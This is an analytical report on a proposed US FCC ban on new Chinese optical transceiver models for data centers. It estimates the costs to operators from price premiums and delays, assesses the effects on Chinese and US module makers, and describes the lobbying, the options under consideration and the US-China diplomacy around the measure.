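All the modules in this cluster cost about $38.7 million (18,432 × 2.5 × $840). Replacing 70% of them at a 25% premium would add $6.8 million, or 0.6% of the cluster's capital cost of $1.1 billion. Spread over five years, that capital cost is $221 million a year, so each month of delay costs $18.4 million.

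The next table adds the two costs together for different premiums and delays.

| Price premium | No delay | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $1.9 million | $20.3 million | $57.2 million | $112.5 million |
| 25% | $6.8 million | $25.2 million | $62.1 million | $117.4 million |
| 100% | $27.1 million | $45.5 million | $82.4 million | $137.7 million |

Delay could cost operators far more than the premium on replacement modules. A 25% premium costs as much as 11 days of delay, and module prices would have to triple before the premium cost as much as a three-month delay. An operator would therefore do better to pay almost any plausible price for modules than to wait for cheaper ones. Counterpoint Research warns that a shortage could delay new clusters by "multiple quarters", which would put the cost at or above the figures in the right-hand column.

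The comparison holds for a cluster of any size, since both costs grow in proportion to the number of chips. The assumptions about capital cost and useful life would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. With a capital cost of $30,000 per chip and a life of six years, a month of delay would cost $417 per chip, still more than the $368 for a 25% premium. NVIDIA's higher module prices would not reverse it either. If transceivers made up 9% of the cluster's cost, the same premium would add $17.4 million, just under the cost of one month's delay.

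The purchase cost could be higher if a shortage raised the price of every module, as Yu expects. The operator would then also pay the premium on the other 30%, for a total of $9.7 million.

The delay formula is cruder. It assumes that the GPUs have arrived and that none of them can work until the last module is in place. An operator that saw the shortage coming could reduce the loss by postponing delivery of the GPUs, starting part of the cluster, or running it with fewer links between switches. But the formula counts only the wasted life of the hardware, and an operator with customers waiting would also lose the profit it expected to earn.

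The industry-wide premium would be large in dollars but small next to total spending. TrendForce forecasts a $26 billion world market for AI transceivers in 2026. A 25% premium on 70% of that would be about $4.6 billion, but the real cost in one year would be well below this because American operators do not buy all the modules and many modules would not be new models. By comparison, Fierce Network reports that Amazon alone raised its 2026 capital spending forecast by $20 billion because of memory prices. Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts combined second-quarter capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $164.9 billion.

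### Why the costs would build up slowly

The illustration assumes that the ban covers every Chinese module the operator wants to buy. If existing models stayed legal, that would not be true for several years. If a fifth of the Chinese modules it wanted in the first year were barred, a 25% premium would cost $1.4 million instead of $6.8 million.

The earliest cost would probably be lost savings on new designs. Cignal AI expects cheaper 800G designs, but if the FCC treated them as new models, operators would have to keep buying the older, more expensive ones. If a new design would have saved 10%, or $60 per module, the operator of the example cluster would pay about $770,000 more for the Chinese share of its 800G modules.

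For 1.6T modules, the cost depends on how many designs suppliers get authorized before the ban. Exhibitors at a Shenzhen trade fair told Yicai (*直击光博会*, 2026) that 800G was still the main product in September 2026 and that 1.6T might not take off until 2027. Many of the modules bought in 1.6T's first big year could be early designs that already have authorization, if their makers can keep getting the same parts.

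The ban would have its full cost once 3.2T modules come out, which is due in 2028. No Chinese 3.2T module would be legal unless its maker had cleared it before the listing or officials granted an exemption. An operator short of modules might be able to run its new switches at an older speed for a while, losing performance but not leaving the whole cluster idle.

Buyers could incur some of the cost early by stocking up. Innolight said in July that almost all its customers had placed firm orders for 2027, and that some large ones had already described the new products they would need in 2028. The ban would threaten the 2028 products more than the 2027 orders. But if operators feared that the FCC would later stop imports of authorized models too, they might order extra spares immediately, and prices would rise before the ban had blocked any modules they needed.

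One vendor told Fierce Network that the ban would "effectively halt" data center construction in the United States. That might be true for a time if all Chinese modules disappeared at once, but it is not a realistic forecast for a ban on new models.

### The program to remove Huawei and ZTE gear

The United States has paid to remove Chinese network equipment before. In December 2020, Congress gave the FCC $1.9 billion to reimburse small telecom carriers for removing and replacing equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The FCC approved cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion, so it could at first promise most carriers only about 40% of their costs. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow another $3.08 billion to cover the shortfall, which brought the funding to 2.6 times the original amount.

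The program is a poor guide to the cost of banning new transceivers because it paid for removal. Carriers had to replace entire networks that still worked, send crews up cell towers, often in remote areas, and destroy the old equipment. A ban on new models would not require operators to replace anything early. Their only extra cost would be the difference in price between a Chinese module and its substitute when they were due to buy one.

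If the government ordered operators to remove Chinese transceivers, replacing 70% of the modules in the example cluster would cost about $27 million at current prices, four times as much as paying a 25% premium on the same number of modules. Labor would add little, since technicians would need about 2,700 hours at five minutes per module.

For the carriers, by contrast, the old equipment's value was a small part of the bill. If US networks only ever contained about $150 million of Huawei equipment, as Cignal AI estimates, the program's final cost would be 33 times the equipment's value. That ratio is probably too high, since the program also covers ZTE and Cignal's estimate may leave out some types of Huawei gear. But it shows why scaling up the program's cost to match the much larger stock of Chinese transceivers would be a mistake.

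The program may still be relevant because its first official budget was far too small and the carriers had a legal claim to reimbursement. Press reports on the transceiver draft mention no compensation, so operators would presumably bear the cost themselves.

### Innolight and Eoptolink

Eoptolink's revenue was 20.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, half of Innolight's, according to China Securities Journal's *光模块企业上半年业绩亮眼* (2026). If both companies earned 61.7% of their first-half revenue in the United States, as Innolight did in the first quarter, their combined US sales were about 38.7 billion yuan over the six months, or $11.5 billion at an annual rate.

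That is the most the two companies could lose at their current size, and under a ban on new models they would lose it only as buyers moved to newer products. Cignal AI names HG Genuine, the module business of Huagong Tech, as the third most exposed supplier. By Cignal's figures, HG Genuine had about 3% of the world market in the first quarter, or roughly $200 million in sales, but that total includes sales outside the United States.

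Both leaders could survive a gradual loss of US sales. Their combined net profit was about a third of their first-half revenue, so they could afford to cut prices to win customers in other countries. Those cuts would hurt Coherent and other rivals, which also sell outside the United States.

Investors sold Chinese optical stocks as soon as Reuters reported the draft. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% on August 5, according to the South China Morning Post, or 14%, according to Bloomberg. Yicai reported in a headline that day that Innolight, Eoptolink and the component maker TFC had lost more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in market value. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) gives a higher total, which may cover more companies or a longer period.

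The fall was small compared with what was at stake. If losing all its US sales would cut Innolight's value by about 60%, a 14% drop would fit investors seeing a little less than a one-in-four chance of that happening. Investors could also have expected a ban to go ahead but Innolight to lose only some of its sales, and there is no way to tell from share prices which explanation is right.

### US module makers

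Shares of Coherent and Lumentum rose 8 to 10% on the August news, according to Caixin figures cited in The Next Web, and Applied Optoelectronics also rallied. In November, when Reuters reported that the measure was moving forward, Coherent gained only 2.2% and Lumentum 1.5%, according to AsiaOne. Investors may have already expected some benefit by then, or doubted that the companies could produce much more.

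Because the US companies' factories are nearly full, they would benefit from higher prices sooner than from higher volume. A 10% price increase would add about $36 million a quarter to the revenue of Lumentum's Systems segment at the same sales volume, though long-term contracts might delay the gain. Applied Optoelectronics could gain the most in proportion to its size. Cignal AI estimates that the company's data center optics revenue was $81 million in the first quarter, so orders worth 1% of Innolight's sales would increase that revenue by nearly a third.

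Moving production to Southeast Asia would probably not raise production costs enough to justify a 25% premium. According to theshuffledeep, the DSP, lasers and other chips make up about 75% of an 800G module's value, and packaging, optics and everything else make up the other 25%. A non-Chinese manufacturer would buy mostly the same chips, so its other costs would have to double for the total to rise by 25%. Innolight gives a lower share for chips, "more than 50%" of material costs, which leaves more room for costs to differ between manufacturers.

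Current profit margins are also high enough to absorb higher costs. Eoptolink had a gross margin of 48.5% in the first half of 2026. At that margin, a $600 module costs about $309 to make. A rival whose costs were 25% higher would spend $386 and could still sell the module for $600 at a gross margin of 36%. A large, lasting price premium would therefore be a sign of scarcity or a requirement to manufacture in the United States.

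Higher prices might not persuade manufacturers to build new factories. Cignal AI thinks Broadcom, Coherent and Lumentum would rather sell high-margin components than make more modules. It expects nobody to benefit from a ban in the short term. It expects contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, Sanmina and Jabil to gain later, but only if they invest heavily and trust Washington not to reverse the rule six months afterward.

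The vendors who spoke to Fierce Network have a similar worry about customers. One feared that companies forced to manufacture in the United States would be "priced out of competition". If customers will pay only 5 to 7% more and American production costs 25% more, the manufacturer has to cover the difference, which would be about $5 million for the example cluster's replacement modules. The ban would protect manufacturers from this only if it also kept out cheaper modules from Southeast Asia.

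### Switch and server makers

Companies such as Cisco sell other manufacturers' modules under their own names, so some of them would have to find new suppliers. They would have to qualify each new module with each switch and network card they support, but would not usually have to redesign their switches. Linear modules would need more work because they depend on the switch's chip.

Tracing parts looks inexpensive unless it uncovers a problem. At the FCC's upper estimate of $10,000 per product for a parts list, a company with 200 products would pay $2 million. The larger risk is losing authorization for the whole switch, a possibility TrendForce raises in I-Connect007. TrendForce also asks whether US cloud companies will eventually drop Chinese vendors from their supplier lists. A switch maker might stop using Chinese modules before any rule required it to, just to avoid redoing an application.

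A ban could help switch makers that sell co-packaged optics. Patel and colleagues describe an NVIDIA switch with 72 sockets, which would cost $72,000 to fill with generic pluggable 1.6T modules. They estimate that the customer would pay $80,000 to $90,000 for the optical parts in the co-packaged version, which cost $35,000 to $40,000 before the switch maker's margin. A 25% premium would raise the cost of the pluggable modules to $90,000 and remove their current price advantage. More of the money spent on optics would then go to NVIDIA and Broadcom.

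The ban could hurt smaller buyers most. One vendor cited by Fierce Network expects hyperscalers to take most of the limited supply of transceivers, as they have with memory chips, and leave broadband and wireless companies short. Equipment makers that serve those companies could lose sales even if the ban didn't cover their own products.

### Chip and laser suppliers

Shares of Marvell, Lumentum and Coherent rose in August, although all three sell parts to the companies the ban would hurt. The rise makes sense if investors expected the three to lose sales only where Chinese modules were not replaced by others.

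The ban might cost chip and laser suppliers a total of roughly $600 million a year in sales. This assumes that Innolight and Eoptolink would lose all of their estimated $11.5 billion a year in US sales, and that other manufacturers would replace 80% of it. The remaining modules would have sold for $2.3 billion and, at Eoptolink's gross margin, cost about $1.2 billion to make. The estimate also assumes that chips and lasers make up half of that cost. Laser makers might lose nothing while the shortage lasted, because other customers would buy whatever Innolight didn't.

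Lumentum and Coherent would bring in more revenue per laser if they used their lasers in their own modules, but at a lower profit margin, since Lumentum in particular has lower margins on modules than on components.

The bigger risk for US chipmakers is that Chinese module makers stop buying from them. An exhibitor in Shenzhen told Yicai that China's optics industry is strong in manufacturing but still needs better chips of its own. If Innolight had to rely on customers outside the United States, it would have less reason to choose American parts once Chinese ones were good enough. Broadcom and Marvell could then lose chip sales for modules that Innolight sells in Europe and Asia, which an FCC ban would not cover.

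## Who supports and opposes the ban, and where does it stand?

The FCC had not published a ban on Chinese optical transceivers by December 5, 2026. The latest substantial news is a Reuters report of November 18, carried by AsiaOne, that the measure was moving forward but the administration could still shelve it. Supporters include the House committee on China and former security officials. The largest American buyers of transceivers and the Chinese government oppose the ban.

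### The restrictions paused in early 2026

In February 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had shelved an earlier plan to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers, ahead of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then planned for April. The Standard carries the full article as *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*, and Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) dates the news to February 12.

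The Commerce Department, not the FCC, was handling these restrictions. Reuters did not list the equipment they covered, so it is unclear whether they included transceivers. The administration also paused four other measures:

- a ban on China Telecom's US operations
- a ban on the US internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile
- a ban on US sales of TP-Link routers
- a ban on sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses

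Two sources said all the measures were meant to stop Beijing from stealing sensitive data or positioning itself to sabotage critical infrastructure. Officials reportedly have similar fears about transceivers.

Even before the pause, Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler held up the measures for much of 2025, saying they needed support from the White House and the commerce secretary, according to two of Reuters's sources. In October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, and China promised to delay export restrictions on rare-earth minerals. Leaders then told the Commerce office that handles foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". In January, the department removed the head of that office.

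Wendy Cutler, a former US trade official, was not surprised by the pause. She said that China had made clear it wanted no new technology restrictions, and that its control of rare earths "ties the president's hands".

Others thought the administration was giving up too much. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, objected that Washington was letting Beijing gain new leverage in data centers while trying to escape Beijing's leverage over rare earths. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump of "selling out our national security". David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty".

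### Why the FCC acted while Commerce held back

The FCC kept issuing restrictions during the truce. It added foreign-made drones to the Covered List on December 22, 2025 (FCC, 2026), and consumer routers on March 23, 2026 (Mondaq). The router listing came less than six weeks after the news that Commerce had paused its TP-Link measure, while Trump was still planning to visit Beijing.

Robots and power inverters followed on July 28, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Reuters describes the FCC as an exception to the administration's general restraint toward China. But these listings rested on findings by a body that the White House had convened, so the agency had support elsewhere in the government and was not defying the White House.

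Diplomacy may partly explain the difference. Most of the recent Covered List entries apply to products from any foreign country, whereas Commerce's paused measures targeted Chinese companies and products. The FCC's entries also exempt models that are already authorized, so officials may have thought the entries were less likely to break the truce.

The Supreme Court increased the president's power over regulators on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It ruled six to three that Congress could not require the president to have a specific cause for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision explicitly overruled a 1935 precedent. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the president can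 now remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will.

The FCC had already listed drones and routers before that ruling, so the ruling cannot be why the FCC started acting before Commerce. It matters more for what happens next, because commissioners who think Trump could dismiss them would find it harder to publish a ban he opposed or hold back one he wanted.

Business groups opposed the FCC's approach before anyone outside the government knew about the transceiver draft. In CCIA's *Multi Association Letter to Chairman Carr on Covered List Expansion* (2026), dated May 20, several trade associations argued that the agency had gone well beyond the authority Congress gave it and was treating American companies as security risks merely for making products abroad.

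### The lobbying over transceivers

Reuters reported the draft ban on August 4. Nine days later, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group for technology companies, sent the FCC a letter asking it to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to its list. ITI warned of damage to data center construction and US leadership in AI, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters article from November 11.

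Microsoft and several other companies also met White House officials from the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. Phoenix's technology news service, in a Chinese summary of the Reuters article, dates the meeting to September. Reuters's November 18 article names six participants: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Cisco and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power.

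The companies mainly argued that a ban could irreparably damage the US lead over China in AI by further slowing data center construction. Executives also told officials that compliance could take up to a decade and that China might retaliate. Microsoft had a particularly large interest in avoiding delays, with 35 data centers under construction in the United States and another 134 planned, according to the market intelligence firm Cleanview.

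John Miller, ITI's general counsel, told Reuters that a ban could arguably bring the construction effort "to a halt". Miller said many cloud companies have already bought their AI chips, which could sit unused until the transceivers arrived. That risk is much smaller if the ban covers only new models.

Reuters did not report how the officials responded at the meeting. The companies evidently did not persuade them to drop the plan, since it was still advancing two months later.

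An industry insider told Yicai in August that transceivers were among the earlier products exempted from the 2025 US tariffs, because American cloud companies had objected. The insider thought a strict import ban was unlikely for the same reason, and expected many exemptions if one were imposed.

Support for the ban has come mainly from Congress. The House Select Committee on China, led by Republican John Moolenaar, said after the August report that a Pentagon-listed company such as Innolight "should not be wiring America's data centres". The committee urged the FCC to keep new China-linked transceivers out of US networks.

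In September, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to stop the federal government from installing Chinese-made transceivers in sensitive government systems. The bill would cover far fewer buyers than the FCC draft, but it shows that some Democrats share the concern about the modules.

Think tanks have added pressure. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) told the FCC on August 7 that the agency's efforts to keep risky equipment out were nearly finished but not complete. FDD was commenting on the Covered List in general, not on transceivers.

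American module makers would gain from a ban, but press reports do not describe them lobbying for one. JPMorgan estimated that a ban could create about $10 billion of new business for US suppliers, according to Yicai. Coherent and Lumentum also sell lasers to the Chinese companies, which gives them a reason not to campaign openly for a ban.

### A ban that starts at 3.2 terabits?

In October, the investment bank Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese transceivers capable of 3.2 terabits per second (3.2T). Two Reuters sources confirmed in November that this threshold was under consideration. A ban with this threshold would be much narrower than the one Reuters described in August, which covered new models, with no mention of a minimum speed.

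| Chinese module | Ban on all new models | Ban only at 3.2T and above |
|---|---|---|
| 800G or 1.6T model already authorized | Allowed | Allowed |
| Revised 800G or 1.6T model | Barred | Allowed |
| New 2.4T model | Barred | Allowed |
| New 3.2T model | Barred | Barred |

Morgan Stanley does not expect makers to increase production of 3.2T modules until 2028, or operators to install them widely until 2029. A ban with this threshold would therefore have almost no direct effect on purchases in 2027, when non-Chinese supply is likely to be tightest. It would also exempt the 2.4T modules that Innolight says it is helping to develop for Google. Reuters notes that the threshold could avoid antagonizing US companies and Beijing while giving American suppliers time to expand.

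The threshold looks like a concession to the companies, but neither Morgan Stanley nor Reuters's sources linked it to the companies' lobbying. The security concerns reported in August don't explain it well, because a new 1.6T module also has firmware and could disrupt a link just as a 3.2T module could. The threshold makes more sense if the main aim is to keep the United States from depending on Chinese factories for the next generation of equipment.

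### China's official response

The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the August report by urging the United States to listen to "rational" voices in both countries' business communities. It warned that China would take all necessary measures if the United States harmed its interests, according to Yicai.

China's Commerce Ministry announced countermeasures on August 5, the day after the Reuters report, banning organizations and individuals in China from doing business with Compliance Testing LLC, a US testing company. The ministry accused the FCC of issuing a rapid series of measures against China and said the company had helped the agency carry them out.

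The ministry was responding to the FCC's existing measures, not retaliating directly for the transceiver draft. Its response shows that Beijing regards the FCC's recent listings as aimed at China, even though most formally cover every foreign country. The response was mild, since the ministry targeted one testing company and did not restrict materials such as indium phosphide.

In November, the embassy said China "firmly opposes the US overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies, and promised to protect those companies' lawful rights. The embassy did not say in either of its statements what China would do if the FCC went ahead.

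Chinese state media have used some of the same arguments as the American companies. Science and Technology Daily called the ban a potential "severe miscalculation" that would do little to contain China. It argued that US data centers already face delays because of shortages of power and transformers, inconsistent state rules and public opposition. It also described the plan as part of a wider campaign against China's AI industry, from advanced chips to robots.

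### Is the draft a bargaining chip?

Some people in the Chinese industry think the United States is using the draft to gain an advantage in trade talks. An unnamed insider told the business magazine Caijing in August that the draft might be a way to pressure China before talks about AI in September. The insider also pointed out that earlier threats of tariffs and trade bans on Chinese transceivers had come to nothing.

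The timeline below sets US measures beside meetings between the two presidents. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) lists the May and September summits.

| Date | US measures | Trump–Xi diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Reuters reports that Commerce's measures are on hold | Beijing summit planned for April |
| March | FCC lists foreign-made consumer routers | Trump seeks to delay the summit |
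| May | | Summit in Beijing |
| July | FCC lists robots and inverters | |
| August | Reuters reports the transceiver draft | |
| September | | Summit in Washington |
| November 16 | Commerce announces tighter AI chip rules | Trump travels to China |
| November 18 | Reuters reports that the transceiver measure is advancing | |
| November 19 | | Meeting in Shenzhen |

The best evidence for the view that the draft ban is a bargaining chip is the February pause, when the administration held back technology restrictions for the sake of a summit. The possible 3.2T threshold also fits this view, because officials could keep threatening a ban for another year or more without disrupting American buyers.

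But the administration has not always held back before summits. The FCC listed routers while the Beijing trip was still pending. In November, just as Trump set off for Asia, Commerce announced a crackdown on China's access to advanced AI chips through overseas data centers and smuggling, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Commerce was therefore no longer avoiding every step that might anger Beijing, although these controls applied to American exports rather than Chinese equipment in the United States.

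The draft also outlasted the September talks it was supposedly meant to influence, and no press report shows US officials offering to drop it in return for a Chinese concession. It looks more like a security and industrial policy whose timing depends on diplomacy than like a bluff, though officials could still trade it away later.

### Where the measure stands

When the FCC published its separate rule on components in September, 华尔街见闻 wrote in *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* that the outcome the market feared most had not happened. Reuters reported in November that officials were still working on the import ban.

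Reuters also attributed the measure's new momentum to revelations about NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The day after the November 18 report, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The tone was warm, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China Briefing reports that the talks ended without changes to tariffs. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip rules and the unfinished tariff deal could test the truce.

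As of December 5, no decision on transceivers appears to have been reported. According to RANE (2026), officials had hoped to publish and apply the ban before the end of 2026, then less than four weeks away. They could still meet that target, because the FCC can list equipment within a day or so of receiving a security finding. But no agency has published such a finding on transceivers, and the FCC has not discussed the plan publicly.

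Companies could keep lobbying over the scope after publication. The FCC soon narrowed its first inverter entry, which could have covered equipment that posed no unacceptable risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).
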